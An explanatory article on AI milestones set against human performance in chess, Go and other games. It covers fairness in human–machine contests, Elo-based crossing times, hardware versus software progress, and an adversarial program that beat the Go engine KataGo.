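# AI milestones set by human performance: what beating the best players measures

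## What it means for AI to catch up with people

Researchers have compared machines with people since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began, most often by having them play games. A human-comparison milestone is an event in which an AI system matches or beats a specified group of people at a specified task, such as defeating the world chess champion or outscoring most entrants in a mathematics contest. Newspapers and researchers use these milestones to date AI's progress. How much progress a milestone shows depends on what the system did and whom it beat.

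Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reported that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. AlphaGo had first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and had then played 30 million games against itself to learn which positions win. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

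Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, set a program called EMPA against 300 ordinary people on 90 simple video games. They told the people only that the arrow keys and the space bar worked and that they should figure out the rest. Most people got the hang of a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions, and so did EMPA. The measure was learning efficiency, meaning how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of practice:

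κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

In one five-level game, EMPA won every level in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, giving it a κ of at least 0.005. A standard learning program of the time needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the other three. Its κ over those 250,000 steps was more than 1,500 times lower. EMPA stayed within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, which is a loose match, but the standard program fell short by a factor of more than 100 on 67 of them.

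People call both results "human-level", but the conditions were different. AlphaGo reached its milestone with no limits on hardware, data or practice. EMPA reached its milestone under at least one human limit, the number of actions it could take before it had to play well. AlphaGo's win is no evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar game in five minutes, and nothing in EMPA's record suggests that it could challenge a champion.

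### Four choices

Anyone who states a milestone chooses a task, the people to compare the AI with, the conditions, and what the result is supposed to show. They sometimes make these choices without noticing.

A loosely worded task is easy to satisfy with a trivial solution. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to set such tests, gives the example of the first book written by a machine. A simple program called Racter met that description in 1984 with a book of near-nonsense that attracted interest only because a computer had written it.

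The choice of people can change the standard just as much. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test in which people and AI agents get the same five or ten attempts at each of 20 unfamiliar games, lists a top human result of 84.3 and a human mean of 43.6 on one of its measures. An agent scoring 60 would be well above the average person tested but well below the best. The figure chosen for comparison is called the human baseline.

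Conditions cover everything the two sides may use, including time, information, equipment and earlier practice. Headlines about milestones omit them more often than any other part. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) recommended that a measure specify both the skill a program learns and the kind of data it learns from. Stating both would make the results of AlphaGo and EMPA hard to confuse. Their recommendation appears in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a catalogue of AI results kept for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Eckersley and Nasser also called human performance a "very arbitrary standard", useful mainly because it is familiar.

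The most contestable of the four is what the result is supposed to show. Early researchers wanted to know whether a computer could reason, but that is hard to test, so they asked whether it could play good chess, which is easy to test. *Toward Better AI Milestones* recounts that a mechanical search with some rules of thumb for judging positions turned out to play chess well without anything one would call general reasoning. Computers did reach the chess milestone, but this did not show that they could reason.

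### Why games became the usual test

Games make the first three choices easy. The rules define the task and determine who wins. Competitive games also have rated players, so a result against one of them places the machine on an existing scale. On the Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used for Go, a 230-point gap corresponds to a 79% chance of winning for the higher-rated player.

Games were attractive as AI milestones for other reasons too. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, points out that people regard skill at "intellectual" games as a sign of intelligence, and playing well takes abilities useful elsewhere, such as planning and reasoning under uncertainty. Games are also easy to simulate. A program can play millions of them inside a computer, while a robot would need years and many replacement parts to get as much practice.

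The same tidiness limits what a win can show. A game is what Cohn calls a "closed world," in which a short tutorial can list every object and legal move. Most of life has no such list, and board games require little language or vision.

### How programs learn to play

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. AlphaGo's reward was zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

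In self-play, the program improves by playing copies of itself, so it never runs out of opponents near its own level. Silver and colleagues drew each opponent at random from earlier versions, because a program that plays only its latest version may become too specialized against that one opponent. After this stage, the program won more than 80% of games against the version trained only to imitate human experts.

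Tree search means choosing a move by working through possible replies several moves ahead. Chess and Go are too large to search completely. Silver and colleagues estimate about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go, which gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. AlphaGo therefore samples many continuations from the current position, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point it adds each move's average result in earlier continuations to a bonus, and follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is large for moves an expert would probably consider and shrinks with every visit. At a new position, AlphaGo estimates who is winning and uses the estimate to update the averages of the moves that led there. When the search ends, it plays the move it has visited most.

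EMPA and AlphaGo both search ahead, but they get their knowledge of a game from different sources. EMPA starts with a built-in vocabulary of objects and events (things push, destroy, chase or pick up other things), keeps whichever set of rules best explains what it has seen so far, and plans with those rules. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from millions of games.

### Performance and competence

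Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance from competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. On a test, performance is the score, and competence is the general ability the testers wanted to measure.

Performance can understate or overstate an underlying ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when experimenters show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at a supported one. They know something about falling, but their clumsiness hides it. A chimpanzee's failure to speak might likewise reflect only a vocal tract unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but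 never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the ability itself was missing. Firestone wants the same care taken when comparing machines with people, and calls this a "species-fair" comparison.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models that solve puzzles correctly also find the intended rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The models had to state their rule as well as give the answer. OpenAI's o3, with programming tools enabled, got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers relied on a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people.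 In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary number that encoded their colour, and deleting the first two.

When the same models received the puzzles as pictures, accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction. o3 produced only 29.2% correct grids but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time, so its score understated how often it found the rule. The comparison with people is limited because nobody had collected rules for their wrong answers, about 19% of the rules behind their right answers were unclear or missing, and they saw pictures while the higher-scoring models read numbers. The models are also no longer recent. Still, a gap of 27% to 7% is large, and it would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

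*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that people who study language models use this distinction almost exclusively to discount the models' successes, and rarely to excuse their failures. The distinction also applies to human scores. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on a related set of puzzles, warns that its averages reflect what paid online workers typically do at a given rate of pay.

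The usual mistake with game-playing programs is to read too much into a win. The best human Go player could also play on a board of another size, or play passable chess, so we expect the same of a program that plays Go that well. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveling the Playing Field* that most game-playing techniques of the time did not guarantee this.

### Seven dimensions of fairness

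Canaan and colleagues also give the most useful checklist for the conditions of a contest. They reviewed complaints about matches between people and machines and sorted them into seven dimensions, each a matter of degree. They doubt that any contest could be fair on all seven. They say which side usually benefits for only some of the dimensions, so readers have to judge the others from the examples.

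Input fairness concerns what each side can perceive, and differences usually favour the machine. In the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI's agents received the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a human player has to click on units one by one to see these figures. EMPA had a similar advantage, since it received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to look at a screen.

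Output fairness concerns each player's speed, precision and available commands. In video games, differences in these also tend to favour the machine. In the EMPA study, the games kept running whether or not a person pressed a key, but paused while the program chose an action. To compensate, Tsividis and colleagues counted actions instead of clock time. Output fairness hardly matters in board games. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, and using a robot arm instead would probably not have made the match fairer.

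Experience fairness is about practice, and which side seems to have had more can depend on whether practice is counted in games or in time. AlphaGo played far more games than any human could, but *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned Go in days, while people need years. Games played seems the better unit for judging how much a learner gets from each game, and by that count the machine has a large advantage in practice. The years people have spent on other games offset part of that advantage.

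Knowledge fairness concerns access to what others have compiled about the game. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used stored tables of openings and endgames, which most competitions forbid human players to consult. Unequal access usually favours the machine. Letting the person study the program's past games, its most frequent openings, or even its source code could reduce the imbalance.

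Compute fairness concerns the amount of calculation available to each side. The machine has the advantage here too, at least if one counts the positions each side examines. One distributed version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Canaan and colleagues compare this kind of search to giving a human player spare boards on which to try out moves. It is hard to use energy as a more neutral measure, because nobody can easily separate the energy a player spends on the game from the energy spent staying alive.

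Psychological fairness is simpler, because people tire and lose their nerve while programs do not. Kasparov mentioned both fear and the need for rest after playing Deep Blue, and Ke Jie, a leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, thought psychology might be the weakest part of human beings. No one knows how many games fatigue and nerves decide.

People regard it as skill when a human player has studied more, calculates further or keeps calm, but the same advantages look unfair in a machine. Sport does limit some advantages between human players, through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but these are rules about input and output.

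Canaan and colleagues thought that common-sense fairness, the dimension concerning knowledge of the wider world, heavily favoured people. A person who sees a coin and a fire on the screen knows to collect the coin and avoid the fire. The researchers' judgement held for the game-playing programs of the period, but it predates today's language models, which absorb much of this knowledge from text. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) measured the effect of such knowledge by redrawing a game to remove familiar cues. Removing some kinds of prior knowledge slowed people from 2 minutes to over 20. A learning program had no such knowledge to lose, so it needed about the same number of actions, 4 million, for each of two versions of a game with the same structure.

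Twenty minutes at five key presses a second is 6,000 actions, far fewer than 4 million. Familiar pictures explain only part of this human head start. Tsividis and colleagues showed every object as a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, and people still learned most games in minutes. They could still rely on more basic assumptions, such as that objects of one kind behave alike and that the same collision has the same effect each time. EMPA had those assumptions built in.

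## Chess: Deep Blue's 1997 win and fifty years of ratings

In the first decades of AI research, many people thought that a machine able to play chess at the highest level would have to be generally intelligent. Claude Shannon, who published an early design for a chess program in 1949, thought the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would act as a "wedge" for attacking more significant ones. AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, includes the passage in *Historic trends in chess AI*. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, went further in 1958, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

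Simon also predicted, in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Ten years later, MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament. It drew one game and lost four, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would need general intelligence, and might then prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue was a fairly direct test of that guess.

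### How Deep Blue played

Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and estimating how good the resulting positions were. The number of positions grows quickly with each move ahead. If each side had only ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Programs therefore use a shortcut called alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined.

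IBM's engineers used special hardware to speed up the search. Deep Blue was a 30-node supercomputer with 480 chips built only to play chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine averaged about 200 million, well below the chips' combined maximum, because a single search could not keep all of them in use.

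Deep Blue's engineers designed how it evaluated positions. They went through chess books for features that make a position good or bad, built these into the chips, and added others to cover known weaknesses of computer players. They then adjusted by hand how much each feature counted. In some positions, Deep Blue used stored tables of openings and endgames instead of searching.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

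Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Over the following year the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but spent most of its time on how the machine evaluated positions. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after these changes Kasparov could not use the same tricks.

The May 1997 rematch was tied 2½–2½ after five games, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match. The games used standard tournament time controls, so Deep Blue had the same limit on thinking time as a human player, but it had no limit on its hardware or stored tables.

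Besides citing his own fear and tiredness, Kasparov argued that IBM should have given him access to Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. This seems reasonable, since the engineers had studied his games and prepared openings specifically for him. But this preparation may not have mattered much, since Canaan and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team as reporting that none of it came up in the match. Kasparov also said that some of the machine's moves showed deep intelligence and creativity, and suggested that human players had intervened in the second game, which IBM denied.

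Journalists had similar trouble interpreting the match. A *Weekly Standard* article titled "Be Afraid" dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as mere calculation, but credited the same program with brilliance and even humanity in the second, where calculation seemed to help less.

IBM retired Deep Blue within months, so there was never a longer series of games from which to work out how strong it was.

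### What the ratings add

Six games are not many. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, combines results from many games into one number per player and predicts scores from the difference between two numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player is rated around 1500 and players above 2000 play at a national standard. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost.

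If Deep Blue had been 50 rating points weaker than Kasparov and half of their games had been draws, it would still have won a six-game match about one time in five, according to the rating formula. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore does not conclude from the 1997 match that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

Ratings also help put the date of a milestone in perspective. For example, an imaginary program might reach a rating of 2000 and gain exactly 40 points every year from then on.

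| Year | Program's rating | Expected score against a club player rated 2000 | Expected score against a champion rated 2850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2400 | 91% | 7% |
| 20 | 2800 | 99% | 43% |
| 30 | 3200 | 99.9% | 88% |

The program's rating rises at a constant rate, reaching the club player's in year 0 and the champion's a little after year 21. But someone who watched only its games against the champion would see hardly any change for ten years, then see its score rise from 7% to 43% in the next ten, and might well conclude that a breakthrough had occurred. The club player would have noticed the improvement two decades earlier. A win over the champion is one point in this steady rise, and which point people notice depends on whose rating they compare the program with.

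Real chess programs roughly followed such a line. Thompson and colleagues put the average gain at 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put it at about 50 a year over four decades and cited an earlier estimate by L. Stephen Coles of roughly 40. The best programs reached a rating of about 2000 around 1980. The chess master David Levy began to take programs seriously around 1977, twenty years before Kasparov lost. Until then, he had seen no point in playing a formal match against any of them.

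Chess program ratings did not rise unusually in 1997. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play thousands of games against each other on standard machines. AI Impacts examined the association's year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no sudden jump equal to ten years of normal progress, though it did note one in 2008 equal to four years. Deep Blue is not on the list because it needed its own hardware, so whether it was ahead of the trend remains an open question.

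### How much came from hardware

Chess programs' ratings rose steadily both because programmers found better ways to play and because computers got faster, but it is surprisingly hard to measure how much each contributed.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four under the Elo formula. The team that built Deep Blue had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning how much hardware it would need to beat Kasparov. Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. This figure measures how closely ratings and computing power rose together, not how much of the progress hardware produced. Software also improved over the same decades, and in a comparison of this kind some of that improvement will be counted as an effect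 of hardware. Thompson and colleagues also mention that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, which fits badly with the idea that software played only a small role.

Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress, though she called the evidence very noisy. Part of that evidence came from an experiment in the 1970s by Ken Thompson, who worked on the program Belle. He had versions of Belle play each other that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Searching one more level takes about six times the speed, so faster hardware helped a great deal, but with diminishing returns. For software, Grace compared two versions of the program Rybka on equivalent machines. The earlier version, the best program of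 2006, was rated 204 points lower than the later one.

The 2008 jump in the Swedish ratings combines gains from hardware and software. The association moved to faster computers and introduced a much stronger version of Rybka at about the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which is a rough guide to the effect of the faster computers, and the top rating rose by more than that.

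A later test produced a result similar to Grace's. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared versions of the program Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster over those years. Giving the old version eight times the computing power gained it 189 rating points, which was 30% or 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the estimate of that gap. The old version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the new one.

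There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between hardware and software. Programmers write for the computers they have, so a modern program may contain ideas that only help on a fast machine. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes comparing old and new programs on both old and new hardware, and uses made-up figures to show how much the results could differ. The new program might beat the old one using 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up. Software would look far more important in the second comparison. "About half" is a fair summary for chess if it is treated as a rough estimate.

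### Crossing times

If a milestone is only one point on a line, it is natural to ask how long the line took to pass through the whole range of human ability. Crossing time is the number of years between a machine reaching beginner level and passing the best people at a task. With steady progress it is a simple division:

crossing time = (best human rating − beginner's rating) ÷ points gained per year

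Chess programs gaining 40 rating points a year would take about 51 years to go from a beginner's rating of 800 to Kasparov's peak of 2851. In October 2020, AI Impacts used the dates of actual programs to estimate how long AI took to cross the range of human performance on five tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | End of range | Crossing time | What marks the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | A program's rating passed the highest human rating |
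| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | A program drew six games with the champion |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years | A program beat the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years | A program beat a strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | A program made fewer errors than a trained person |

These endpoints are not equivalent, and some of them are rather shaky.

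For chess, AI Impacts chose 2006 because Rybka then had a rating of 2902 against Kasparov's 2851. That is a stricter standard than winning one match, but Rybka earned its rating against other programs and Kasparov earned his against people, and ratings are strictly comparable only among players who have met. The group's own history of chess dates superhuman play to 1997, which would make the crossing time 40 years. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, puts it in 2005, when a grandmaster last challenged a top program and lost badly. The starting date has even less support, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The crossing time also depends on the rating assigned to a beginner. Stafford's figure is about 1000, and at 40 points a year, starting there instead of at 800 shortens the crossing by five years. Starting from an average club player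 at 1500 would shorten it by more than 17.

The estimate of how long AI took to cross the human range in draughts starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. Nobody recorded a rating for it, but according to a later history of computer draughts, it beat novices easily. The estimate ends in 1994, when a program called Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) concludes only that Chinook was close to the best player's level. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) provides a much firmer endpoint, reporting that researchers had produced an unbeatable draughts program. Using 2007 as the endpoint would lengthen the crossing from 38 years to about 51.

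The Go estimate has no proper starting date because early programs seldom played in tournaments against people. Its endpoint is better reasoned than most of the others. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in three games in May 2017, which is even weaker evidence than Deep Blue's six. But a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him more than half the time. This inference assumes, as Elo does, that differences in strength add up across opponents.

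StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, has the least secure figures. The start date is the year the game came out. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, chose it after private discussions with StarCraft programmers, who thought a program could have beaten a new player from the beginning. The endpoint is the defeat of a professional by DeepMind's AlphaStar. The professional had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa describes this as a high professional level, but his table labels the range "beginner to superhuman". He adds that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. A stricter endpoint would make the crossing longer, but these data don't show by how much.

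AI took only three years to cross the human range on ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. That range is odd because it is based on so few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at the median score of five people, the researchers themselves and a few friends, and took the upper end from a single annotator with a 5.1% error rate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project with a similar method, treated that 5.1% as average human performance. It counted a program as a beginner at about twice that error rate and as superhuman at half of it. By those thresholds, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

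Changing the endpoints therefore changes the crossing time for chess by about a decade and for draughts by a little more, but the board games still took decades, compared with a few years for ImageNet. Millions of people have played chess and a few have devoted their lives to it, so human skill ranges from novices to extreme experts. Hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet photographs, so its short crossing time may partly reflect a narrow range of human skill, as well as the fast progress in image recognition after 2012.

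### What chess strength carried over to

Hofstadter's guess was wrong. Deep Blue and later programs beat the best human players even though they could only play chess. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained part of the reason in remarks quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He wrote that chess programs capture some of the abilities people use in chess, but depend on the game's limited effective branching. A good search can ignore most of the possible moves in chess, which is true of few other problems.

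In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Programs did it in less than twenty, but they learned from games how to judge positions instead of using Deep Blue's evaluation, which consisted of facts about chess. AlphaZero, a later program, used similar methods for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each.

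Strong chess play has since spread to cheaper machines. Hsu suggested in 1999 that a faster version of his chip might let a desktop computer defeat the world champion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states that any budget smartphone can now do so.

Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* describes top-level chess as having survived the arrival of superhuman programs but changed in fundamental ways. Players now routinely study with these programs. AI Impacts suspects that the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, would have been lower without them. If so, the programs have helped raise the human record against which they are measured. The date in the table would still be the same, because Rybka's 2902 in 2006 was already higher than Carlsen's peak.

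## Go: AlphaGo's win and the later defeats of stronger programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules are simpler than those of chess, but for almost twenty years after Deep Blue's win, no program could beat a top professional at Go.

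Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has more legal moves. Chess has about 35 a turn, so looking six moves ahead without shortcuts means searching 1.8 billion positions, which Deep Blue could have done in nine seconds. Go has about 250 a turn, so the same search covers 240 trillion positions and would have taken Deep Blue two weeks. Go positions are also harder to judge, as Silver and colleagues point out. IBM's engineers could list features that make a chess position good. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a fight elsewhere on the board many moves later.

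AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using millions of numbers adjusted during training. AlphaGo's policy network produced the move probabilities that guided its tree search, and its value network estimated who was winning.

Tree search remained important in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when combined with tree search.

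### The match with Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Each side had two hours of thinking time.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators. Canaan and colleagues recount that one expert, Pedro Domingos, saw the move as creative, while another, Jerry Kaplan, attributed it to clever programming. Lee won the fourth game after playing a surprising 78th move. AlphaGo's network had assigned a very low probability to a human playing either move.

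### Holding hardware equal

The day before the match began, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo represented less progress than it seemed to. DeepMind had tested many variants of the program that beat Fan Hui, and the largest ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more hardware than any earlier Go program had reportedly used. The smallest variant had 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and Brundage judged it only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs.

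Changing the hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Google DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at about 3,100. If AlphaGo on the smallest hardware was rated 2,200, then software accounts for about 300 points of the 1,200-point lead and hardware for the other 900. This split is rough because the tests used different thinking times and Crazy Stone did not use graphics processors.

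Brundage also wanted to adjust for effort and for the human games AlphaGo had learned from. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people included experts in computer Go. Only one or two people worked on Facebook's rival program, which was also improving quickly.

Later versions of AlphaGo are a good test of this argument because they needed much less hardware to play. Several ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

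| Version | Known for | Hardware used to play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, using a twelfth as many TPUs. Its rating was 1,446 points higher, which probably understates the improvement in software. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of a program built to reproduce AlphaZero, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 points. If AlphaGo gained as much from each doubling, having twelve times the hardware added about 700 points to the older version's rating. On equal hardware, AlphaGo Zero would have led by more than 2,000 points.

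To measure where some of the improvement came from, DeepMind also trained networks of different designs on the same set of games and used each with AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Brundage's argument therefore fits the 2015 program well but explains very little of the progress over the next two years.

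However, these comparisons count only the hardware used to play, and AlphaGo Zero needed far more than the four TPUs in the table to learn. During training it spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a game of 150 moves took about a minute. It played 4.9 million games in three days. Played one at a time, they would have taken more than nine years, so over a thousand games must have been running at once.

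### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random play. At each position in a self-play game, its tree search used the network's suggestions to find a better move than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = (result − predicted result)² − Σ (search's preference for a move × log of the network's probability for that move)

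The result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Σ is the sum over all the moves. The first part is large when the network's prediction of the winner is wrong, and the second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search rates highly. The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. An improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network a better example to learn from.

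DeepMind trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human experts. This network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero did not need the human games that Brundage wanted to adjust for.

Brundage had said in advance that he would think the methods more general if they succeeded from self-play alone or achieved superhuman play in other games. Both happened by the end of 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which, according to Canaan and colleagues, beat other leading programs at Go, chess and shogi.

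The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that such programs start from a blank slate. According to Canaan and colleagues, he argued that people supplied the rules and the tree search, and that the programs could not handle variations of a game without more training. His objection limits what AlphaZero shows about general intelligence, but it does not support the earlier view that AlphaGo's success depended on knowledge of Go. The designers built in a search method that had not produced champion-level Go play on its own.

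### How many lifetimes of practice

A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, a generous estimate for a career. Dividing the number of games each program played against itself by 182,500 gives a conservative estimate of how many times more practice it had than a professional.

| Program | Self-play games | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 30 million | about 160 |
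| AlphaGo Zero, on overtaking the version that beat Lee | about 2.5 million | about 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after three days | 4.9 million | about 27 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after forty days | 29 million | about 160 |

The 2.5 million games is an estimate. AlphaGo Zero overtook the older version after 36 hours, so the estimate takes half the games from its three-day run, but the program may not have played at an even rate. The 13 lifetimes assumes ten games a day and would rise to 67 at two games a day.

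This is not entirely fair to the program, because a professional learns much of what people know about Go from teachers and books. Silver and colleagues note that people built up this knowledge from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to discover it for itself. But the 2015 program had human examples and still played 30 million games against itself. Surveys of AI researchers therefore treat beating the best players after a human number of games as a separate milestone.

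AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Human beginners first learn a few basics, including the ladder, a chasing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, after it had learned much more advanced tactics. Its strength therefore didn't reliably show which simple things it knew.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat it.

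The researchers started the attacking program with a small network with random weights and had it play against fixed copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights. Since a random player would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, the researchers began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. They then let KataGo search further ahead.

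The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, KataGo then got no points for areas that still contained a few of the attacker's stones. Because this win could be attributed to the scoring, the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a flaw in how KataGo played.

The new attacker sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which even amateurs know to do. Instead, it typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the entire ring.

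The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. KataGo was using 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), and Wang and colleagues estimated that this made it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

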